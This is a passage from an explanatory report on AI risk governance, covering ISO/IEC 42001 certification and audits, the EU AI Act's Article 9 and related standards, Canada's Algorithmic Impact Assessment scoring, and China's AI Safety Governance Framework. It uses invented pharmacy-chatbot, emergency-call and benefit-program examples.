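
Suppose the chain licenses its language model from a supplier and writes this entry. (The entry is invented.)

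| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Control | A.7.6, data preparation |
| Status | Excluded |
| Justification | The chain does not train or adapt the model. The supplier prepares all training data. The risk assessment found no risk that this control would reduce, and no law or contract requires it. |
| Related control | A.10.3, suppliers (included) |
| Approved by | Chief pharmacist |

An auditor would ask for the supplier's contract, to see whether the supplier has taken on this work, and for the part of the risk assessment that supports the exclusion. The auditor would also ask whether anyone at the chain prepares data that the chatbot uses. Since the redesign, the chatbot has copied its doses from a table that an employee built by taking figures from leaflets and converting the units. A mistake in a medicine's dose would reach every customer who asked about that medicine. The auditor would want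 to know what method the employee followed, who checked the work and what happens when a manufacturer changes a leaflet.

The auditor would probably reject the exclusion after asking those questions. SureCloud's *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls*, a guide from a company that sells compliance software, warns that an exclusion without a credible reason becomes an audit finding. The chain would then have to include A.7.6 and write a procedure for maintaining the table. The auditor might trace a few doses back to their leaflets to check that staff follow the procedure, but would not verify the whole table.

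### The companion standards

Other ISO/IEC standards supplement ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) adapts the general method of ISO 31000 to give guidance on managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives a method for assessing how an AI system affects people and society, which helps with clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that organisations cannot be certified against either document. An organisation can also pass an ISO/IEC 42001 audit without using them, because the standard mentions ISO/IEC 23894 only in notes and leaves the choice of method open.

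ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) applies to the certification bodies that employ the auditors. Most are private companies, and national accreditation bodies check their competence. Unaccredited companies can also sell certificates, so a buyer should look for the accreditation body's name as well as the auditor's.

ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025) bars certification bodies from advising their clients on AI management or risk management, and from carrying out clients' internal audits under another name. Each auditor needs at least four years of work in IT or data protection, but only one year of work related to AI. One year is not much preparation for questioning machine-learning engineers, although the audit team as a whole must know the client's technology and line of business.

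A client may tell the certification body that material such as source code or raw data is too confidential to show. The certification body then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that material. If it can't, the audit does not go ahead until the client arranges access. The certification body may therefore certify a company without seeing the code of its main product.

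### Two audit stages, surveillance and recertification

The first audit has two stages, as for other management standards. In stage 1, the auditor reads the main documents, including the scope, the risk criteria and the Statement of Applicability, and judges whether the organisation is ready. In stage 2, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to check whether the organisation does what the documents describe. The auditor records each unmet requirement as a nonconformity. The organisation must correct any major nonconformity before it can be certified, but a credible plan to correct a minor one is usually enough.

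The certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). Surveillance audits are shorter and cover only part of the system. Before the three years are up, the organisation goes through a fuller recertification audit or loses the certificate. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, announced its certification in November 2024 and completed its first surveillance audit a year later.

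Amazon received its certificate eight months before ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, so its auditors worked without that standard's AI-specific rules. Japan's accreditation body, ISMS-AC (2026), opened its scheme the day after the rules appeared and accredited its first two certification bodies in January 2026. By March 2026, BSI (2026), a large British certification body, held accreditation from American, British and Dutch bodies. Few organisations can have completed a full three-year certification cycle yet.

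### Whether a certified company can sell a risky product

The chain could pass its audit with the original chatbot in two ways. The simpler one is through lenient risk criteria. As under NIST's framework, a chief pharmacist who tolerated ten dangerous overdoses a month could have approved the chatbot, and a manager could accept the residual risk.

An auditor has limited power in that case. The company's AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, so a breach of medicines law would be a problem. Its impact assessment must cover harm to customers, so leaving out overdoses would be a nonconformity. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the audit team to be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system that failed. But if the chain has recorded all this properly and broken no law, the auditor has no basis in the standard for ruling that ten is too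 many.

A company can also choose a narrow scope. The chain could certify only the program its head office uses to summarise meetings, leave out the chatbot, and put "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on the website where customers ask about doses. Certification bodies must name the version of the Statement of Applicability on each certificate and state that the certificate does not authorise product labelling, but customers rarely read it.

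Certificates vary widely in scope. JIPDEC's *ISO/IEC 42001 認証事例紹介* (2026) reports on a seminar where NTT DATA, a Japanese technology company, explained that its certificate covered one product, a generative AI assistant. Amazon's certificate covered four named services. Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Drives Shift to Formal AI Governance*, a vendor's blog post, says OpenAI has described its certified management system as covering its consumer and business products and models. A narrow scope can be a sensible way to begin, while a broad one leaves an auditor with limited days less time to examine each product.

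Defenders of the standard reply that a document for every kind of organisation can't do much more than this, for the same reason that NIST sets no figure. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* describes the standard as a way of managing AI risks across an organisation rather than examining particular applications. On this view, the limits have to come from outside the standard, and *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that context, a contract or the law has to define unacceptable risk. Certification still requires a named manager to accept the residual risk in writing and an outsider to read the file every year. Products can also be certified separately, and ISO (2025) confirms that such schemes can build on an ISO/IEC 42001 audit.

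The reply is convincing about the limit itself, but less so about secrecy and scope. ISO could require certified companies to publish their risk criteria, or require certificates to list the AI products they leave out, without setting a limit, and it does neither. A business customer can ask for the scope, the Statement of Applicability and the risk criteria before signing a contract, but a parent on the pharmacy's website doesn't have the bargaining power to get them.

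Some certified companies encourage customers to scrutinize them less. In a press release, *Among the Giants* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), the Malaysian technology company Aventra Group announced its certificate and claimed that clients could now "entirely bypass" their months-long supplier reviews. The certificate doesn't support that claim, because those reviews assess whether a product is safe for the buyer's purpose, which the auditor did not assess.

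*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that the certificate also doesn't prove compliance with the EU AI Act. It has been easier to assume otherwise since March 2026, when European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard. A company that follows a European standard is presumed to meet the Act only once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard for that purpose, and a different standard, EN 18286, is meant for the Act's quality management duty.

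### What the data show about certificates and audits

No reliable public count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates appears to exist. In its release, Aventra says it is among "fewer than 400 organizations worldwide" with a certificate, but it gives no source and benefits from seeming exclusive. If the figure is roughly right, certification is still rare, and most of the organisations that named the standard as an influence in the McKinsey survey were presumably using it without a certificate.

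Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a certification company's summary of ISO's yearly survey of certificates, gives totals for 16 standards but none for ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 27001, its information security counterpart, had 96,709 certificates. The survey draws on CertSearch, a global database set up by IAF (2021), an association of accreditation bodies that closed at the start of 2026 and has a successor. The database has gaps. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, does not require German certification bodies to upload their certificates and says that doing so may even be unlawful (*No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*). *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for language-model applications, calls the evidence on adoption "thin".

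Information about audit results comes mostly from the companies that passed. Amazon reported no findings from its surveillance audit. *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (iomtoday.co.im, 2026) reports that Dynascale, a technology group on the Isle of Man, had no nonconformities in its first audit. Companies don't publicize failed audits, so these reports cannot be used to estimate how often auditors find problems or which clauses cause the most trouble. Certification bodies have that information and could publish it without naming clients.

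There is also no evidence that certification makes AI products safer. The closest evidence comes from information security. Prima Pagina News reported that Accredia, Italy's accreditation body, and a university cybersecurity laboratory found 524 weaknesses in the web services of companies with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and 683 in those of companies certified only for quality management. If the groups were of similar size, the security-certified companies had 23% fewer weaknesses per company. But companies that seek a security certificate may have been more careful to begin with, and Accredia accredits the bodies that sell the certificates. A similar study of ISO/IEC 42001 would be harder to carry out, because a chatbot's wrong answers are harder to count than a website's weaknesses.

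## The EU AI Act's risk management duty for high-risk systems

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to manage the risks those systems pose to people. A provider that breaches its duties under the Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, whereas a company that drops the NIST framework or loses its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may lose customers. EU lawmakers postponed Article 9 in July 2026, and it will now apply from 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

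The listed uses include recruitment, credit scoring and ranking emergency calls. The regulated products include medical devices, toys and lifts, where the AI is the product itself or a part that keeps it safe. General-purpose models have separate rules.

The pharmacy chatbot from the earlier sections is not on the list, so Article 9 would cover it only if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. A chatbot that copies doses from leaflets probably doesn't count as one. Because the Act sorts systems by type of use, its high-risk rules cover a credit-scoring program that has never harmed anybody but may not cover a chatbot that causes five overdoses a month.

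A program that ranks emergency calls is a better illustration. Suppose a company sells ambulance services a program that listens to each call and suggests how urgently to send help. (The program and its figures are invented.)

### Article 9 step by step

The European Commission's *Article 9* describes a risk management process that the provider repeats throughout the system's life. The 2026 amendments left its ten paragraphs unchanged.

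The provider **identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks** to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. The call program might classify a heart attack as indigestion. It might also interpret the speech of callers with strong foreign accents less accurately, which threatens both their health and their right not to be discriminated against.

The provider must then **estimate and evaluate the risks** from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. For example, dispatchers are supposed to check each ranking, but after a few busy weeks some will accept whatever the program suggests. Misuse appears in the estimation step but not in the identification step, and one clause links the provider's measures only to the risks identified. This gives providers a weak argument that they must estimate the risk from inattentive dispatchers but need not reduce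 it. It is weak because a later paragraph covers all risks "identified and evaluated".

After the sale, the provider collects reports from its customers and uses them to look for risks it missed. If hospitals find that patients in the slow queue were sicker than the program had rated them, the provider reopens the assessment.

The provider chooses measures in the same order as in Guide 51. It first removes or reduces each risk through design "in as far as technically feasible". For example, the call program could be allowed to raise a call's priority but never to lower it. The provider then adds controls for risks that it cannot eliminate, such as sending any call the program cannot reliably interpret straight to a human. Finally, it gives customers information and, where appropriate, training, taking into account what their staff are likely to know.

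The risk that remains from each hazard after mitigation must be acceptable, and so must the overall residual risk. A provider therefore can't offset an unacceptable risk from one hazard by greatly reducing the risk from another.

**The provider must test the system before it goes on sale**, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The chief pharmacist followed good practice by choosing a limit before testing, and the law will require something close to this for high-risk systems. The call program's threshold might be that it ranks fewer than one in 1,000 cardiac arrests too low. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 recordings of cardiac arrests with no such mistakes.

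The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a city buys the program and then dismisses half its dispatchers, the resulting delays are largely outside the provider's assessment.

### Who judges the residual risk

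Article 9 requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who judges this or by what standard. In practice, the provider judges first, and for most listed high-risk uses it also checks its own compliance, so no outsider has to see its criteria before the system goes on sale. A national authority can later request the documentation and disagree with the provider's judgment.

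Article 9 still gives a provider with a lenient criterion for acceptable risk less discretion than NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 does. On a plain reading, a provider that meets its own criterion must still make a design change if it is technically feasible and would reduce the risk further. Providers will no doubt dispute how much cost matters. The passage on design does not mention cost, but the paragraph on scope limits the whole article to risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce.

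### The deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment

The provider of the call program doesn't know that one ambulance service covers a district with many recent immigrants, or that another has no interpreters at night. Article 27 gives some deployers, the organisations that use a system, a separate duty to study such effects before they first use it. In the text that lawmakers adopted in 2024, the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), this fundamental rights impact assessment has six parts:

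- how the deployer will use the system in its work
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the use is likely to affect
- what specific harm they could suffer
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Most private employers that use a recruitment tool are exempt, but the tool's provider is not.

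The deployer sends the results to the national authority. Article 27 does not require the deployer to set an acceptance criterion or to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. An ambulance service could complete the assessment by accurately describing a serious risk to callers with accents and setting up a complaints line, and then start using the program. Discrimination law would still apply.

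In December 2025, two human rights organisations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, published a voluntary guide that sets out a more demanding method. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the guide treats the assessment as a decision point before deployment and includes consulting the people affected, monitoring the mitigations and informing the public. European standards bodies also plan a technical report on the subject. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed it as under development in July.

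### Why the EU wanted its own standards

Article 9 is about two pages long and gives no method for estimating risk. The EU leaves that detail to harmonised standards, which two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write at the Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow these standards. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if a company follows a standard that has been cited in the Official Journal, an authority that doubts the company's compliance has to disprove it.

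Adopting the AI standards that ISO and IEC had already published would have been quicker, but the Joint Research Centre wanted more. Besides its earlier objection to managing risks to an organisation's objectives, it had two other reasons. The Act regulates individual AI systems, whereas the main international standards mostly concern how an organisation runs itself. The standards also leave so many choices to the organisation that an authority would struggle to tell whether a particular product complied.

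In 2024 JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI, declined to develop two key standards with ISO and IEC, including one on risk, ETUC reported at the time. The decision gave the committee control over the content but created more work for companies that sell worldwide, which may now have to satisfy both sets of standards.

### The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228

The committee's draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), appeared in May 2026 as prEN 18228. The 71-page draft takes its approach from product safety and some of its definitions from medical device standards. It states that it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", which rules out the ISO 31000 reading of risk.

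The process traces each hazard to a harm. In the call program, the hazard is that the software recognises accented speech poorly. In one scenario, it misrecognises a caller's report of chest pain and ranks the call low. The hazardous situation is that a patient with a heart attack waits in the slow queue. The harm is the damage to the patient's heart, along with the unequal treatment. Writing out the chain helps a provider see where to intervene, for instance by training the software on more accented speech or by having a nurse ring back everyone in the slow queue.

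The draft's clauses follow Article 9 closely.

| Step | Article 9 | prEN 18228 |
|---|---|---|
| Set criteria for acceptable risk | Implied by paragraph 5 | Clause 4.4 |
| Identify hazards, including those from misuse | Paragraph 2(a) and (b) | Clause 6.2 |
| Estimate and evaluate the risks | Paragraph 2(b) | Clauses 6.3 and 7 |
| Test | Paragraphs 6 to 8 | Clause 8 |
| Choose measures in order | Paragraph 5(a) to (c) | Clause 9.1 |
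| Judge the residual risk, for each hazard and overall | Paragraph 5 | Clauses 9.3 and 10 |
| Learn from use after the sale | Paragraph 2(c) | Clause 12 |

Its main addition, in the first row, is that the provider must establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the draft sets no acceptable levels. An annex covers the evidence behind the criteria. For the call program, a provider could use the error rate of experienced dispatchers as evidence and might decide that the software must do at least as well. A manager's feeling that ten overdoses a month was tolerable would be harder to justify, since the draft, like Guide 51, ties acceptable risk to the current values of society. Two careful providers could still set different limits for the same kind of product and both follow the standard.

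### Can discrimination be given a probability and a severity?

Engineers developed product-safety methods for physical injuries such as burns, crushed fingers and electric shocks. The draft extends these methods to fundamental rights by defining harm as injury to health or "interference" with those rights. Under the definitions reproduced in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue page for the draft, the affected person need not know about an interference, so the definition includes a caller who never learns why the ambulance was late. An interference also need not cause any loss. For example, reading someone's private data without consent interferes with a right even if nothing else happens.

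The probability of unequal treatment can often be measured. Suppose an ambulance service receives 10,000 urgent calls a month, 500 of them from people with strong foreign accents. The program ranks 6% of those callers too low and 2% of everybody else:

500 × 6% + 9,500 × 2% = 30 + 190 = 220 mistakes a month.

The provider then releases an update that halves the error rate for everyone except callers with accents:

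500 × 6% + 9,500 × 1% = 30 + 95 = 125 mistakes a month.

The total number of mistakes has fallen by 43%, and no group is worse off than before. A provider that counted only mistakes would report a clear success, even though callers with accents are now six times as likely as others to be ranked too low, up from three times.

This is a fair objection to a single total, but product-safety methods don't require one. Under Article 9, the provider judges each hazard separately, so it can list poor recognition of accents as its own hazard, with its own limit on the gap between groups. According to the draft, severity need not be a number, and a provider could rank interferences by how many people they affect and how easily it can correct them.

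The gap is hard to measure in practice. To show that the program meets the one-in-1,000 threshold for callers with accents, the provider would need about 3,000 recordings of cardiac arrests from those callers alone, which would take most ambulance services many years to collect. The provider may also need data on ethnic origin, which EU privacy law protects strictly. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the Act, extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems where strictly necessary. An ambulance service could therefore use such data to check the program on its own callers.

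It is harder to decide what gap would be acceptable, because EU discrimination law has no general ratio that separates lawful from unlawful treatment. When a neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage, a court asks whether the practice has a legitimate aim and whether the means are appropriate and necessary. The same gap might therefore be lawful in one service and unlawful in another that had a better program available. Critics of the product-safety approach object that a company can't settle this in advance with a threshold, and that calling a violation of rights an "acceptable risk" treats a right as something to trade against convenience or cost.

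The draft standard tries to meet this objection by distinguishing absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to limit under certain conditions. An annex covers how to set acceptance criteria for interferences with rights. One argument for this approach is that accepting a risk does not permit the harm. A carmaker accepts some small chance that the brakes will fail and is still liable to the person it injures. Similarly, a caller who suffers discrimination can go to court whatever the provider's risk file says. The Act also requires somebody to judge the residual risk to rights in any case, and written criteria at least give an authority something to check.

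The product-safety method seems to help providers find and reduce unequal treatment, but it gives them little help in deciding how much can be allowed to remain, so it matters who chooses the criteria. The draft notes that consultation, including with people the system affects, helps in setting the criteria, and it allows representatives such as advocacy groups to speak for those affected. A provider that consults only its own engineers is likely to miss what matters to a caller who struggles to make herself understood.

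The same concern applies to writing the standards. The committee's projects are confidential during the work, and the German standards body charges at least €173.40 for the draft. A complainant argued to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, that the process must respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the rule of law. The European Commission replied that it reviews each harmonised standard before citing it. The Ombudsman has since asked for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November. The EESC, a committee of employers, unions and civil society groups that advises EU institutions, takes a firmer position in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*. It wants standards in general to remain technical tools that do not regulate workers'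 rights at all, which would be difficult for a risk standard that covers recruitment software.

### The quality management standard, EN 18286

Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning the policies, roles and records they use to ensure compliance. EN 18286:2026 sets out how to build one. The October 2025 draft, sampled in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers design, data, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and serious incident reporting. In the draft, quality means compliance with all the requirements the Act places on providers. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 chooses its own AI objectives, but under EN 18286 the main objective comes from the law. An annex matches the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so certified companies can reuse some of their work.

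National standards bodies rejected the draft standard in the public enquiry that closed in January 2026 and sent 1,288 comments. The committee revised it, and a second vote closed in June. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. It is the first and, as of late October, only harmonised standard for the AI Act.

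Because of the citation, a provider that follows EN 18286 is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links the standard mainly to Article 17. A provider still has to show by other means that its risk management meets Article 9, because prEN 18228 remains a draft.

### What happens to prEN 18228 next

The public enquiry on the risk management draft opened on 7 May 2026. National bodies then ran their own consultations, Finland's from 10 May to 9 July (SFS, *Ehdotuksen tiedot*, 2026) and Germany's from 11 September to 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). No result appears to be public yet.

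If the national bodies approve the draft, CEN and CENELEC can publish it without a second vote, under an emergency procedure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The committee would then address the comments in the next version. This saves time, but a serious objection to how the draft handles rights could go unanswered in the first edition. If the national bodies reject the draft, as they did with EN 18286, the committee will have to revise it before publication.

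### The new dates

Article 9 does not apply yet, partly because the standards are late. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The amending regulation also cites the slow creation of national authorities and assessment arrangements. Lawmakers adopted the regulation on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*.

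| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring and emergency calls | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation also narrows the second group. A part of a product now counts as a safety component only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, so software that only makes a lift more convenient no longer qualifies. The Commission may waive particular requirements for products already covered by safety laws that protect people equally well.

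As of May, the risk management standard, prEN 18228, was due to be published on 30 March 2027. The Official Journal cited EN 18286 three months after its adoption. If prEN 18228 is published on schedule and its citation takes as long, the Official Journal will cite it around the end of June 2027, about five months before Article 9 applies to the listed uses. That leaves the call program's provider little time to set its criteria, collect thousands of recordings and redesign whatever fails, so it would be sensible to start from the draft standard.

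## Canada's scored questionnaire and China's table of risks and measures

Canada and China link risks to mitigations more directly than Article 9 of the EU AI Act, under which a provider must work out for itself which mitigations a risk calls for. Canadian federal departments fill in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score determines their duties. China's AI Safety Governance Framework includes a table of measures for each risk.

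### Who has to complete the Canadian assessment

The questionnaire is part of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a binding policy for federal institutions that has been in force since 2019. The directive covers systems that make or contribute to administrative decisions about clients. An administrative decision is one that an official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests, for example by determining whether they receive a benefit.

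The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers a system even if an officer makes the final decision. Departments have to assess these systems whatever their subject, from commercial fishing licences to disability benefits, whereas the EU's strict rules depend on a list of high-risk uses. The directive doesn't cover private companies, so the pharmacy chain wouldn't have to complete the questionnaire.

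The assistant deputy minister in charge of the program is normally responsible for the assessment. Staff complete it at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when they publish the final version on the government's open data portal. They must also update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

### From answers to an impact level

The current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) contains examples of both. Risk questions include how long the effects of a decision could last, whether the algorithm is hard to explain, and whether the training data represent the people served. Mitigation questions include whether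 the department consulted the people most affected, whether it logs cases in which staff override the system, and whether clients can challenge a decision.

Suppose a department wants a program that approves or refuses applications for a disability benefit. (The program and its points are invented, but the maximums are the real ones.)

| Risk area | The department's main answers | Points | Maximum |
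|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Serves a disadvantaged group, under close public scrutiny | 13 | 22 |
| System | An outside company built and configured it | 8 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Learned from past cases, hard to explain | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | Social assistance | 4 | 8 |
| Impact | A refusal is difficult to reverse and can affect someone for years | 31 | 52 |
| Data | Medical details, partly in free text | 31 | 55 |
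| Raw impact score | | 96 | 169 |

The raw score is 96 out of 169, or 56.8% of the maximum. A score of up to 25% puts a system in Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% in Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% in Level III (high) and anything above that in Level IV (very high). The benefit program is therefore in Level III, unless the department has enough mitigation points to earn a deduction.

The deduction takes 15% off the raw score if the department has at least 80% of the mitigation points. Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, it needs 62. Suppose it has 61. It gets no deduction, and the program stays in Level III. Then somebody notices that the department could publish its procedure for testing data for bias, and suppose that this earns one more point. Now

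96 × 0.85 = 81.6, and 81.6 / 169 = 48.3%,

which is Level II.

### What each level requires

An appendix to the directive sets the duties at each level. The Secretariat has revised the directive since 2023, and existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a paper that adapts the NIST framework to Canada. The table below combines the 2023 text with the proposed revision in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) and notes where they differ. A department would need to check the details against the version now in force.

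| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review, with published findings | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Analysis of effects on different groups | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Notice to clients | None in 2023, plain-language notice in the proposal | Plain-language notice | Notice with more detail about the system | Notice with more detail about the system |
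| Final decision | The system may make it | The system may make it | A human must make it | A human must make it |
| Approval before launch | None in 2023, assistant deputy minister in the proposal | None in 2023, assistant deputy minister in the proposal | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board |

For the benefit program, the main difference between Levels II and III is who makes the final decision. At Level III a human has to make it, so the program could only advise, while at Level II the program may refuse a disabled applicant by itself. The department moved the program from Level III to Level II by publishing a document, which did not change how many mistakes the program makes.

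At every level, departments must consult their lawyers early, monitor results and tell clients how to challenge a decision. They must also test the data and the model for accuracy and bias before launch, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes. But the directive sets no pass mark for those tests, and it doesn't rule out any system because of its score. A program with the maximum 169 points can go ahead if the Treasury Board approves it. At the top levels, the directive therefore specifies who accepts the risk but doesn't limit how much they may accept.

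### How the scoring behaves

The 80% rule makes the deduction all or nothing. A department with 61 mitigation points gets no deduction, the same as a department with none, while one with 62 gets the same deduction as one with all 77. The deduction lowers the impact level for a wide range of scores. Raw scores from about 86 to 99, a third of the Level III range, fall to Level II, and scores from about 128 to 149, just over half the Level IV range, fall to Level III. A system with 149 points, 88% of the maximum, would then no longer need the Treasury Board's approval or a second expert reviewer.

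Departments need some incentive to plan mitigations early, and 80% is a demanding mark, but the deduction comes off the whole score, whichever mitigations earned it. Seven of the questions on procedural fairness concern the audit trail, for example whether it records which version of the software handled each case. A good audit trail helps an applicant who appeals, but not one who gives up after an unjust refusal. It would be more logical to let each mitigation offset only the risk it reduces.

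The weights also produce odd results. The impact and decision areas, which together cover what the system does to people, are worth 60 of the 169 points. A system with all 60 and nothing elsewhere would score 35.5% and fall in Level II, "moderate impact". Any real system would score some points elsewhere, but a simple formula that uses little data and cuts off people's income could come fairly close to this case. The data area is worth 55 points, more than the impact area, so a system can score high because it draws on sensitive files from many sources.

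The guidance on unknown answers is harder to defend. If staff don't know the answer to a question, they should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it isn't sure it has, but it can understate the risk when applied to risk questions. Staff who haven't studied how long a refusal affects people could record the effects as brief. In the example, 12 points' worth of such answers would lower the raw score to 84 and put the program in Level II without any deduction. Several questions, including the one on bias in the training data, limit the problem by offering "unsure" as an answer. The Secretariat could add that option to the rest and score it as a risk.

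One published assessment placed a system just below the boundary between Levels I and II. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that manages the workload of employment insurance claims records a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. These scores appear to use the previous scale, with maximums of 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation, which an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page sets out. On that scale, the system scored 24% for risk, which put it in Level I, and 63% for mitigation, which was too low to earn a deduction from the risk score. Three more risk points would have put it in Level II. Because it was in Level I, the department did not have to commission a peer review, analyse the effects on different groups or notify claimants.

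There is no sign that the department aimed for the lower level. But a department could easily do so, because the questionnaire is public and anyone can try out different answers. Published results even list the points beside the answers. One example is PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, in which the federal procurement and pay department assessed an AI assistant meant to clear a backlog of pay cases and scored it at Level II. Publishing the points is still the right choice, since it also lets outsiders recalculate a score they doubt.

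PSPC completed its assessment in the design phase, when many of the mitigation questions begin with "Will you" and a department earns points by promising to act. The second assessment, before launch, is meant to check whether the department kept those promises, with questions such as whether it has tested the system on clients with different disabilities. By then the department has built the system around its provisional level, and adding a human decision-maker would be expensive, so the people filling in the form have a strong incentive not to find that the system needs one.

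Peer review is the main outside check, but only projects at Levels II to IV require it (Government of Canada, 2025). A department that underestimates its risks enough to score Level I therefore also avoids the expert who might have noticed the error. Under the 2024 proposal, reviewers would examine the assessment as well as the system, which would help at the other levels. The responsible official would also approve a summary of how the system meets the directive and send it to the Secretariat before launch. Even at Level I, this would create a record naming the official responsible, though it isn't an independent review.

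*Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's public register of AI systems, makes the general point that the effect of impact assessments depends on institutional incentives and on how organisations carry them out. In Canada, the department that wants the system also answers the questions about it. It is not known whether departments skew their answers. To find out, independent reviewers would have to rescore a sample of published assessments, especially those that scored just under a boundary, and compare the results.

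The Secretariat knows that the scoring needs attention. Its team calls the questionnaire a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a nonprofit research group that has followed the revisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* left both the scoring and the adequacy of measures for low-impact projects to later reviews. The Secretariat has since added questions and points, including up to 17 points for the system area, previously worth none. It has not changed the 80% rule or the 15% deduction.

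### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

China's framework has no score that could be manipulated. A national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, led the work on version 1.0, and the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, arranged its release in September 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes that version as a "toolbox" rather than a new binding law. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025.

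TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* separates risks inherent in the technology from risks that arise when people use it. The inherent risks concern models and algorithms, data, and the systems that run them. The risks in use include false content online, crime, manipulation of opinion and damage to social ethics. Version 2.0 adds a third class for wider consequences, such as effects on employment. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see growing concern in version 2.0 about abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. NIST's list of generative AI risks does not include loss of control.

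The framework sets out two kinds of response. Technical countermeasures are for the people who build and run AI, and cover areas such as training data, algorithms and computing facilities. Governance measures are mostly for government and industry as a whole, and include ethical rules, ways to trace AI services, and channels for the public to report problems. A table matches risks with responses.

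The row on bias and discrimination in version 1.0, for example, comes under models and algorithms. It covers the risk that a system's output will discriminate, such as by ethnicity or religion, because developers built in their own prejudices, intentionally or not, or trained it on poor data. The technical countermeasure is to set and follow standards for secure development, from design through to maintenance, to remove as many flaws and discriminatory tendencies as possible. Among the governance measures, ethical standards and ethics reviews are most directly relevant to this risk.

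If this framework applied to the Canadian benefit program, its developers would know to look for bias at every stage, not only before launch. The framework doesn't specify which groups to compare, how large a gap to allow or who decides whether "as many as possible" is enough. Its advice is about as general as a subcategory in the NIST framework and much more general than most rows in NIST's action table for generative AI.

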